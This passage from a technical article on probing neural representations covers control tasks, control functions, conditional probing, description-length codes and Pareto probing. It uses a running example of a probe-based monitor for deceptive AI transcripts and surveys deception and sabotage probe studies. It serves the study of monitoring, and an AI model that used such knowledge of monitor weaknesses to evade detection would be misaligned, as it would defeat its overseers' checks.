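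Later work supports a similar assumption for newer models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. They proved that, under mild conditions, different prompts have different last-token representations with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared the last-token representations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical. They found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits either.

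The proof still allows two occurrences of a word to have the same representation, because a decoder-only model computes a token's representation only from that token and the ones before it. "Love" has the same representation at the start of "love is blind", where it is a noun, and at the start of "love your neighbour", where it is a verb. BERT can tell the two apart because it reads the whole sentence. In a decoder-only model, a monitor that reads the last token has access to everything in the conversation. The proof does not cover a monitor that averages over tokens, like the one in the deception example.

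If the assumption holds, mutual information cannot be used to distinguish one network from another. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved their result for untrained models, so the last token of a random network holds as much information about any label as the last token of a trained one. Pimentel's team accept this consequence. A perfect probe would show only how far sentences determine their labels, which is a fact about language rather than the network. They conclude that looking for syntax in representations may not be well grounded. For the deception monitor, the inequality implies that a perfect probe of the activations could do no better than a perfect reader of the full transcript.

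### Three objections to control tasks

Pimentel's team agree that probes need a baseline, but they object to how Hewitt and Liang construct one. The first objection is that the control task removes ambiguity. It gives "love" the same label everywhere, so a probe never needs context to tell whether the word is a noun or a verb. The team argue that the resulting task may be rather trivial and unlike natural language.

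How much this matters depends on how ambiguous the real task is. In the team's English data, the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and knowing the word type reduces that to about 0.26 bits. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, knowing the word type reduces the entropy from 4.48 bits to about 1.01. The team warns that such estimates tend to be too low. The control task therefore omits a small part of tagging and a larger part of dependency labelling.

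The second objection is that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. The table returns the label a word type had in the training text, or the most common label if the word type did not occur there. This reaches the ceiling on control accuracy described earlier. If 5% of the test tokens have word types that are not in the training text, and the most common label is right for 14% of those tokens, the table scores 95.7%.

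Hewitt and Liang had stated that ceiling themselves, and they intended the task to reward only memorisation. The objection therefore describes the design correctly but doesn't show a flaw in it. It does show how narrow the design is, because a probe with a low control score could not reproduce this table from the representation but might still be very good at learning other kinds of rules.

Thirdly, the team question whether researchers should penalise memorisation at all. Knowing a language involves memorising a great deal, most obviously its words. For example, learners have to memorise that "the" is a determiner, because they can't work it out from a rule. A researcher who maximises selectivity therefore prefers probes that are bad at memorising, even though competent speakers do it all the time.

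This objection seems weaker than the others because it doesn't distinguish the network's memory from the probe's. If BERT has memorised that "the" behaves like a determiner, its representation can reflect this, and even a selective probe can find it. Hewitt and Liang were worried about facts that the probe memorises from the researcher's labels. But this distinction has no meaning in terms of mutual information, so Pimentel's team are at least consistent.

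As evidence that unselective probes mislead, Hewitt and Liang pointed out that the MLP mislabelled company names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural proper nouns. Pimentel's team reply that more complex probes are more accurate overall, so a researcher who relies on a selective probe will misread the representation more often. On tagging, though, the MLP's lead was only 0.1 percentage points, which is weak support for that claim.

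### Control functions and the gain

As a replacement, Pimentel's team propose control functions. A control task keeps the representations and changes the labels. A control function **c** keeps the labels and transforms the representation in a way that strips it of some information. The researcher then trains one probe on the full representation and another on what remains. The difference in information is the gain:

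*G* = *I*(*T*;*R*) − *I*(*T*;**c**(*R*)) = *H*(*T*|**c**(*R*)) − *H*(*T*|*R*)

Because **c**(*R*) is computed from *R*, the gain equals the information that *R* adds about the label once **c**(*R*) is known. The data-processing inequality implies that the true gain is never negative.

The team's control functions remove context by mapping each token's representation to its word type and then replacing the type with a fixed vector. One version uses fastText word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. The other uses a one-hot code, which only identifies the word. In both cases, the gain indicates how much the rest of the sentence contributes.

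They tested a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The results for five languages, in bits, were:

| Language | Entropy of part-of-speech tags | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain | Gain on dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
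| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |

The percentages are shares of the entropy of the labels. On part-of-speech tags, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% in each. On dependency labels, it beat fastText in all eleven, but by at most 12%, in English. BERT also beat the one-hot code on part-of-speech tags in every language, by 7% to 31%. The team conclude that most of the information needed for tagging is in the words themselves, so tagging is a poor test of what a contextual representation adds.

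Six of the part-of-speech gains are negative, which the theory rules out. The explanation is that the team could only estimate the gain by subtracting one probe's cross-entropy from the other's, and each probe has its own error:

true gain = estimated gain + KL(BERT probe) − KL(control probe)

The estimated gain for Turkish is −0.13 bits, but the true gain is at least zero, so the BERT probe must have been at least 0.13 bits further from its optimum than the fastText probe was from its own. The team attribute this to finite training data, because learning to recover from BERT what fastText provides directly is hard with a limited sample. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated gain is negative for Finnish, with 162,584 training tokens, and positive for Marathi, with 2,997.

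These errors also affect the positive gains. A better probe always tightens the lower bound on a single mutual information, but the gain is the difference between two estimates. It rises with a better BERT probe and falls with a better control probe. The 0.16 bits for English could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which because nobody can calculate the two error terms.

### The reply from ease of extraction

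The negative gains suggest that the probes measured how hard the information was to extract rather than mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain the difference with an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information does not account for the work needed to make a prediction, including breaking the code. Yet the readable version is clearly more useful. They see BERT as doing something similar to decryption when it processes a sentence, and conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

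*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* partly concedes this, acknowledging that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract and that better representations should make their probes easier to learn. But it treats ease of extraction as not yet properly defined. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, for example, because an MLP with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. The paper recommends that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously, but does not attempt this itself.

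Three of its six authors soon co-wrote *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020). That paper agrees that optimising a probe only for performance reveals nothing about the representation, but finds that optimising only for simplicity also fails. The simplest probes extracted more part-of-speech information from one-hot codes than from BERT, because a word's identity is the best single clue to its tag and a one-hot code presents that identity in the simplest form. The paper proposes reporting the trade-off for each representation, as the best accuracy that probes reach at each level of complexity.

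Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the theory itself. They replace the true probabilities with the beliefs of a learner that has seen a particular set of *N* labelled examples, *d_N*. The information that the representation offers this learner is

*I*_θ(*R* → *T* | *d_N*) = *H*_θ(*T* | *d_N*) − *H*_θ(*T* | *R*, *d_N*)

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies, which score the learner's beliefs against the true distribution. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this quantity, so a network can make a sentence more informative by processing it. The quantity can also be negative. With very little data, BERT's high-dimensional representations led the learner to overfit and do worse than it would have using only label frequencies. A negative value can therefore be a finding about limited data, whereas under the 2020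 theory it could only be an error. With unlimited data, and a learner whose possible beliefs include the true distribution, the measure converges to ordinary mutual information and the earlier conclusion holds again.

Newer work still relies on the distinction between having information and being able to use it. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, note that a maths problem with a unique answer already contains that answer in Shannon's sense, so whether training a model adds information about the answer is the wrong question. They tried to rule out that a probe learns the task from its labels by giving it no correct labels. They trained language models by reinforcement learning with random rewards and measured how much the models' accuracy on arithmetic problems improved.

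In one experiment, two checkpoints of the same model trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The earlier checkpoint began at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 0.6 percentage points over 16 runs. The later one began at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points, and its best run reached 80%. The average is the safer figure because choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers. This method measures what further training can bring out of a whole model, so it does not replace a probe that reads one frozen representation.

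### Whether control tasks and control functions are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They first defended Hewitt and Liang's question by rearranging the formula for cross-entropy:

*H_q*(*T*|*R*) = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*;*R*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

The entropy of the labels is fixed, so a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a probe that closely matches the true probabilities. Zhu and Rudzicz identify the latter with the probe learning the task. Comparing losses can therefore rank representations wrongly. With labels of 1 bit, a representation that holds 0.53 bits has a loss of 0.64 with the cautious probe from the earlier example, while one that holds only 0.45 bits has a lower loss, 0.55, with a perfect probe. But any low loss still guarantees that the representation holds a lot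 of information, as Pimentel's team had argued. Hewitt and Liang were also concerned with probes memorising labels word by word, which is not quite the same as closely matching the true probabilities.

Zhu and Rudzicz then compared the two controls as ways to choose a probe. They measured selectivity in cross-entropy, as the loss on the random labels minus the loss on the true ones, and showed that its error as an estimate of *I*(*T*;*R*) has the same form as the error of the estimated gain. Each is a difference between two divergences, one for the real task and one for the control. They conclude that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent, under three conditions:

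- the random labels are independent of the representation;
- the randomised representation is independent of the true labels;
- the probes have the same settings, so that they fit the real task equally well.

The original methods do not meet these conditions. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random labels from ELMo, which it could not have done if the labels were independent of the representation. FastText vectors reduce the uncertainty about English tags from 3.61 bits to 0.39, so they are far from independent of the true labels. Pimentel's team also tuned each probe separately. The equivalence therefore applies only to idealised versions of both methods.

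Zhu and Rudzicz trained MLPs on multilingual BERT to tag English, French and Spanish. They ran more than 10,000 configurations, varying the size, learning rate, weight decay and number of training steps, then ranked them once by selectivity and once by gain. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish.

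Zhu and Rudzicz describe the criteria as agreeing highly, noting that the correlations are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, which they call very strong baselines. But those correlations are also only between 0.06 and 0.18, so the two criteria would often select different probes. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of control, because switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the ranking about as much. The criteria agree better on rules of thumb: both favour a little weight decay, and without it both prefer one hidden layer of about 40 units to larger MLPs and to a linear probe.

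### Conditional probing

A control function compares two probes that see different inputs, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that this is the same procedure as an ordinary baseline. The researcher trains one probe on the representation *φ*(*X*), trains another on a baseline *B*, such as a word vector without context, and subtracts:

Perf(*φ*(*X*)) − Perf(*B*)

This can undervalue a representation that complements the baseline. Suppose a word's identity determines the tag for 90% of tokens, and a representation encodes the tags of only the other 10%. The representation would score far below the baseline, even though it encodes the tags that the baseline misses.

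Conditional probing corrects this by giving the baseline to both probes:

Perf([*B*; *φ*(*X*)]) − Perf([*B*; **0**])

The brackets join two vectors into one, and **0** is a vector of zeros that replaces the missing representation. The score now counts only what the representation adds, with no penalty for what it omits.

Instead of mutual information, Hewitt and colleagues estimate 𝒱-information, which other researchers had introduced. This measures how much the best probe from a chosen family 𝒱, such as the linear probes, can reduce uncertainty about a property. The choice of family is a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. If the family contains every possible function, 𝒱-information equals mutual information and the data-processing argument applies. The argument fails for a restricted family, and a network can create usable information by converting its input into a form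 that probes in the family can decode.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the open question of which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better. They used linear probes, with ELMo's context-free input layer as the baseline. In the ordinary comparison, the lower layer scored 0.20 bits above the baseline and the upper layer 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. For a finer set of English tags, the gap between the layers shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.01. Much of the lower layer's lead thus came from information already in the input, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, although a small lead remained.

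RoBERTa showed a similar pattern over its twelve layers. Part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but only the part already available from the input layer decayed. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the input layer did not change the trends.

Conditional probing also corrects for some of the memorisation that control tasks were meant to expose. If a probe can learn a label for each word type from the baseline alone, subtracting the baseline's performance removes the benefit. But a representation can only improve on the baseline if the baseline doesn't already predict every label. In the deception example, the script determines whether the model lies, so a baseline that identifies the scenario predicts every label in the familiar scenarios. To use the method, the developer would need scenarios in which the model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth.

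## The case for measuring effort: how many bits the labels cost

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* left ease of extraction undefined. In the same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a way to measure it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They observe that a large probe can learn random labels about as well as real ones, but they argue that random labels take more effort. Real labels follow a regularity in the representation, so a small probe or a few examples are enough, while random labels take a large probe or many examples. Accuracy doesn't capture this effort because it measures only the probe's final performance.

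Hewitt and Liang revealed the difference by shrinking hidden layers and reducing the training data. Voita and Titov consider both methods indirect ways of accounting for effort, and propose measuring it directly, in bits.

### A sender and a receiver

Suppose a sender has the representations and their labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The codelength is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label exactly. The transmission is hypothetical, since only its theoretical length matters.

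If the sender and receiver have the same probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.07 bits at 0.95, and 4.3 bits at 0.05, so a label takes many more bits when the probe is confidently wrong. Without a probe, the sender can treat all *K* possible labels as equally likely and use log₂ *K* bits for each. This uniform code is the usual point of comparison.

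The receiver does not have the trained probe and cannot train it without the labels, so the codelength has to include the bits needed to convey the probe. Under the principle of minimum description length, which gives the method its name, the best description is the one with the shortest total length. Voita and Titov use two codes that account for the probe in different ways.

### The online code

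In the online code, the sender and the receiver agree in advance on the kind of probe, its random starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both parties train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The receiver ends up with a trained probe without ever receiving its weights. For *S* blocks, the codelength is

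*L*_online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ₊₁ | *X*ᵢ₊₁)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *Y*ᵢ₊₁ and *X*ᵢ₊₁ are the labels and representations of block *i* + 1, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. The sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts labelled "deceptive" or "honest" and sends the labels in four blocks. If the labels follow a regularity in the representation, the probe improves quickly. To keep the arithmetic simple, let it give every correct label in a block the same probability. For comparison, the last column has labels that the developer assigned by flipping a coin for each transcript:

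| Labels sent | Training examples so far | Probability of each correct label | Bits, real labels | Bits, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 0 | 0.50 | 125 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 125 | 0.80 | 40 | 125 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 0.90 | 38 | 250 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.95 | 37 | 500 |
| Total | | | 240 | 1,000 |

The coin flips take 1,000 bits only if the probe learns to give both labels equal probability. A probe that overfits and puts 90% on one label every time would be wrong half the time and need about 1.7 bits per label, for a total of roughly 1,650.

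Labels from a control task would take fewer bits to encode than separate coin flips, because each repeated unit keeps its label. Suppose the transcripts come from 200 scenarios with five runs each, in random order, and the developer flips one coin per scenario. A probe that memorised perfectly would then need about 310 bits to encode the labels. That isn't much more than 240 bits, so a short codelength does not rule out memorisation. The developer still has to compare it with the codelength of the control labels.

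The online code has no separate term for the bits needed to learn the probe, but we can infer their number. If the code takes 240 bits in total, and the final probe, trained on all 1,000 examples, needs 50 bits to encode the real labels, the other 190 bits come from having to learn the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the same kind of gap regret, and argues that it should not be negative under any reasonable training procedure.

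### The variational code

The variational code includes the probe explicitly. The simplest version would transmit every weight and then the labels, but this would take far too many bits. Hewitt and Liang's MLP-2 has about two million weights for ELMo, or about 66 million bits at 32 bits per weight. The uniform code encodes all the part-of-speech labels in the training set in only about 5 million bits.

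Most weights don't need that much precision, however. The variational code replaces each weight with a probability distribution that expresses how exact the weight has to be. The two parties agree on a prior distribution *α* over the weights, and training produces a new distribution *β*. The codelength is

*L*_var = KL(*β*‖*α*) − E_β Σ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, measured by how far its weights have moved from the prior. The second is the number of bits needed to correct its errors, averaged over weights *θ* drawn from *β*. For example, let the prior for a weight be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that stays at the prior needs no bits. One that is near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs 3.3 bits, and a standard deviation of 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. Training minimises the sum of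 both terms, so the probe becomes more complex only where this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description of the probe.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied both codes to deep networks. With ordinary training, a network could fit random labels on its training images of handwritten digits. When they trained it to minimise the variational codelength instead, the codelength of the random labels converged to that of the uniform code, and the weights held no information. With the true labels, the total codelength fell below that of the uniform code, and about half of the bits were used to encode the weights. Each image had its own random label, so the network had no repeated inputs whose labels it could reuse.

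### Results on the part-of-speech task

Voita and Titov ran both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. They used MLP-2 with 1,000 units per hidden layer, a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Besides ELMo's two recurrent layers, they probed layer 0, the input layer, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. Each cell gives the result for the true labels and then for the control labels, with accuracy in percent and codelength in kilobits:

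| Layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control labels than on the true ones, yet the control labels cost 64% more bits with the variational code. At layer 1, they cost more than five times as much. (Voita and Titov write that control labels are at least twice as expensive, but this is true only of layers 1 and 2.)

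They call codelength correct at layer 0 and accuracy incorrect, meaning that a good measure should favour the real task. But the accuracies do reflect what layer 0 contains. A control label depends only on the word type, which layer 0 largely reveals. The true tag sometimes depends on the rest of the sentence, which layer 0 omits, so no probe could get every tag right. Codelength also shows that the control labels take much more effort to learn, even though the probe ends up predicting them better.

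The variational code also shows this effort in the size of the probe, because the prior that Voita and Titov chose encourages training to remove unneeded neurons. They started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. What remained was:

| Layer | True labels | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

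At layer 1, the probe for the true labels keeps about 40,000 weights and the probe for the control labels about 307,000. Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes by hand to find that a small probe was enough for the true labels. The variational code finds a small probe during training.

Codelength also separates layers that accuracy does not. The true labels take fewer bits to encode at layer 1 than at layer 2, with both codes and for all five random seeds that Voita and Titov tried. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 with one seed (97.48% vs. 97.31%) and at layer 2 with another (97.48% vs. 97.38%). But the control labels also take fewer bits at layer 1, so this doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better. If selectivity were measured in bits, as the difference between the two codelengths, layer 2 would be more selective.

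### Stability across probes

The main practical advantage claimed for codelength is that it doesn't require a search for a good probe. Voita and Titov tested this with ten probes, combining one or two hidden layers with five sizes from 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task with eight probes and on the real task with two, but the real task had the shorter codelength with all ten.

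At layer 1, the number of bits needed to encode the true labels hardly changed across the ten probes, staying between 82 and 85 kilobits with the variational code and between 87 and 96 with the online code. The control labels took from 468 to 648 kilobits with the variational code and from 477 to 790 with the online code, and the smallest probes needed the most. The control labels therefore always took more bits than the true labels, but how many more depended on the probe, so a researcher reporting the difference has to say which probe was used. All ten probes were MLPs reading one language model for one task, so this is limited evidence that tuning is never needed.

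### Untrained networks as a baseline

Random labels are one baseline for a probe, and a randomly initialised network, which Hewitt and Liang also tried, is another. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random matrices. They compared the two networks on seven tasks, including naming the type of a phrase (constituents), naming who did what to whom (semantic roles) and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). These are some of their results for layer 1 with the online code:

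| Task | Accuracy: trained / random | Kilobits: trained / random | Kilobits: input layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 462 |
| Constituents | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 175 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 60 |

The random network needs more bits than the trained network on every task, except at layer 2 on coreference with the variational code, where it needs slightly fewer (54.3 vs. 56.8 kilobits). It usually still needs fewer bits than the input layer alone, since even random weights mix in some information from neighbouring words. On coreference with the online code, however, it needs more than the input layer.

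Accuracy may not hide the difference on part-of-speech tagging. The gap is only 2.1 points, but the error rate nearly doubles with the random network, from 2.2% to 4.3%, while the codelength rises by about half.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the test data cause much of the problem. They examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. By their count, a probe could get 97% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank right by remembering their labels. When they removed these items, a linear probe was 83% accurate on the language model BERT and 25% on a randomly initialised copy. Their reported drops imply that the accuracies were about 97% and 66% before, so the gap grew from about 31 to 59 points without any change to the probe.

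They conclude that codelength may be unnecessary for large datasets, though they say they aren't criticizing it in general. Filtering the test set does seem a simpler remedy for a probe that relies on repeated items. Their theoretical argument is weaker, because it uses a textbook approximation in which a probe with *p* weights trained on *n* examples has a codelength of about (*p*/2) log *n*, whatever the representation. For a linear probe on ELMo, this gives around 460 kilobits for the probe alone. Voita and Titov's online code used only 88 kilobits for a larger probe and all its labels together, so the approximation does not seem to describe the codes Voita and Titov used.

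### Reporting accuracy and complexity separately

Codelength adds the bits needed to describe the probe to the bits needed to correct its errors, so a bit of complexity counts as much as a bit of error. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues don't fix the relative weight of complexity and error. They train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. They summarise the curve by the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, but advise against reporting this number without the curve.

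The method requires a measure of complexity, and they try several. For linear probes, they use either the rank of the weight table, which counts the independent directions that the probe reads, or the nuclear norm, a smoother relative of rank that also reflects the size of the weights. For MLPs, they shuffle the labels across the training examples, train the same kind of probe on the result, and record its accuracy. Unlike a control task, this shuffles labels between tokens, so separate occurrences of "ran" can have different labels, and it measures accuracy on the training data instead of held-out text. In another version they also shuffle the words, which stops the probe from using sentence structure to memorise labels.

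On part-of-speech tagging, probes with little capacity to memorise were about as accurate as large ones. When complexity was measured by nuclear norm, BERT was less accurate than word vectors without context at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the ease of the task, because a dictionary of the labels seen in training already gets 86% of English tags right. They recommend full dependency parsing, in which the probe must recover the whole tree. On that task, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57 in English, compared with 0.40 for fastText vectors, although fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi (0.27 vs. 0.25).

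A Pareto curve gives more information than a codelength does, but it may not rank one representation above another. If one representation is better for simple probes and another for complex ones, the researcher has to decide which kind of probe matters more. Codelength avoids that decision because the choice of code already sets how probe complexity is weighed against accuracy.

### What the number of bits depends on

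Pimentel and colleagues object that the result depends on the prior, which a researcher can choose to favour particular probes. In the earlier example, a weight near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits under a prior with a standard deviation of 1, and 5.9 bits under one with a standard deviation of 10. The choice of code can also matter. On handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code needed 22.2 kilobits, while their best online code needed only 4.1. Voita and Titov found much better agreement between their two codes, and suggest that the particular variational method explains the difference.

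The online code has no prior over weights but depends on the block schedule. If the sender in the worked example had used a first block of 500 labels, the real labels would have taken 537 bits instead of 240, with the same data and final probe. Voita and Titov reduce this effect by starting with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the amount at each step. Results are comparable only if they use the same schedule.

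The amount of data is a more serious problem because it can change which representation has the shortest codelength. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that the online codelength is the area under a probe's loss curve from the first example to the last. With few examples, this area mostly reflects how fast the probe starts learning. On the same part-of-speech task with 461 examples, ELMo's layer 0 gave the shortest codelength, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 1's codelength was 43% shorter than layer 0's. They also warn that on small datasets the result varies with the order of the examples. The worked example's 1,000 transcripts are much closer in number to the smaller dataset, so a developer who used codelength to choose a layer might choose a different one after collecting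 more transcripts.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss first. Surplus description length counts only the loss above the target, and a simpler measure counts the examples needed to reach it. With a target of 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 examples and layer 2 needed 474,838, while layer 0 did not reach the target with all the data. With 461 examples, no layer reached it, so the method returned a result of insufficient data instead of a best layer. The researcher still has to choose a target and a kind of probe, but a monitor's developer may have a clearer idea of what loss is acceptable than of which prior is right.

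### Codelength in studies of monitors

Researchers who build monitors do not seem to have adopted codelength. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, reports AUROC and the share of harmful steps caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also compare deception probes by the area under the curve. *Caught in the Act* (2025) adds checks for correlated features, but it does this by removing directions from the representation and tracing which inputs affect the result. One likely reason is that someone who runs a monitor needs to know how much it catches at a given threshold, which codelength does not measure.

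Codelength is still in use elsewhere. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform code by the online code to compare how well models of different languages encode features of speech sounds. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) measures information about gender, perhaps the application closest to a safety concern. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with control tasks for a time-series model, on the expectation that a selective probe will not compress the control labels at all. Even the ELMo probes would fail by that standard, since they compressed the control labels at layer 1 about tenfold.

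Some monitor studies already train probes on increasingly large sets of examples, as an online code requires. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 examples, and performance was still improving at the largest size. It scored them on SHADE-Arena, a separate set of agent tasks, whereas an online code scores each probe on the next block of the training data. A short codelength would therefore show that the labels are easy to learn from those examples, but not that the monitor works on new tasks.

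## Does control accuracy measure the capacity of the probe?

Control accuracy does not measure the probe's capacity alone, though it is still often read that way. Hewitt and Liang's statement that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself" supports this reading. For example, *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, attributes any above-chance accuracy on its control task to the probe's capacity.

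A network can influence how well a probe learns random labels, even though it can't have encoded those labels in advance. To learn that "ran" has the label 10, the probe has to recognise "ran" in new sentences, and the network's representation determines how easy that is.

As an extreme example, suppose the representations in the deception example merge the 100 scenarios into 50 pairs, so that no probe can tell the two scenarios in a pair apart. In about half of the pairs, the coin flips will label one scenario "deceptive" and the other "honest". A probe can be right on only half of the transcripts from those pairs, so even a probe with unlimited capacity would have a control accuracy of about 75%.

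### The same probe on different representations

Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of ELMo's layers contradicts the assumption. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives these control accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Probe | Proj0 (untrained) | ELMo1 | ELMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 75.7 | 71.2 | 65.2 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 95.5 | 92.8 | 88.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 84.2 | 83.0 | 78.3 |
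| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 88.1 |

Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. It falls from left to right in all four rows, by 5.9 to 10.5 points, even though the probe is the same across each row. The probe still matters more in this experiment, since replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 on the part-of-speech task raises control accuracy by about 20 points or more for every representation.

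This fits Hewitt and Liang's explanation that word identity is harder to recover from the upper layer. They cite Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who trained probes to predict nearby words and also found that word identities were most accessible in untrained networks.

The effect can be much larger. In Li and Subramani's experiments on inflection, a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a control accuracy of 87.1% at the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors, and 45.5% a quarter of the way up the network. Both layers have 4,096 numbers per token, so the probe has the same number of weights in each. Selectivity rose by 47.5 points between the two layers, from 4.1 to 51.6, and 41.6 points of that rise came from the fall in control accuracy. If control accuracy measured capacity, the same kind of probe would have lost almost half its capacity between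 the two layers.

Control accuracy also depends on how often each repeated unit, such as a word type, occurs in the training data. With less training text, more held-out tokens have unfamiliar word types, which lowers the ceiling on control accuracy for any probe. If the share of held-out tokens with familiar types fell from 95% to 80%, and guesses on the rest were still right one time in ten, the ceiling would fall from 95.5% to 82%. Even a familiar word may occur too rarely for the probe to learn which parts of the representation identify the word and which reflect its context. These effects probably help explain why training on fewer sentences made Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes more selective, even though the number of weights stayed the same.

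Barez and colleagues describe control accuracy as a baseline for how easily a probe can extract random patterns from the representation. This description fits the figures better than one that mentions only the probe. Hewitt and Liang come close to it, for instance when they warn that some layers are easier to memorise from than others.

Some researchers use random labels to measure the representation rather than the classifier. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) sorts BERT's representations into groups and gives every member of a group the same random label, plus or minus. It then finds the number of dimensions at which a hyperplane, the flat boundary that a linear probe draws, can separate the plus groups from the minus groups for half of all such labellings. The manifold capacity is the number of groups divided by this number of dimensions, and it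 is high if the groups are compact and well spaced. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses a related measure, in which the hyperplane must separate one group from all the others. Giving each group a random label is very similar to what Hewitt and Liang do with word types, but here the classifier is always a hyperplane, so differences in the score come from the representation.

### A contradiction between two tests

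Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, encountered the problem when two tests of the same method gave opposite results. They wanted to find out what GPT-2 encodes without training a separate classifier on its representations. In their method, GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by one of its words and outputs a symbol for that word's part of speech. They train a prefix that acts like 200 extra tokens in front of the text, and keep GPT-2's own weights frozen.

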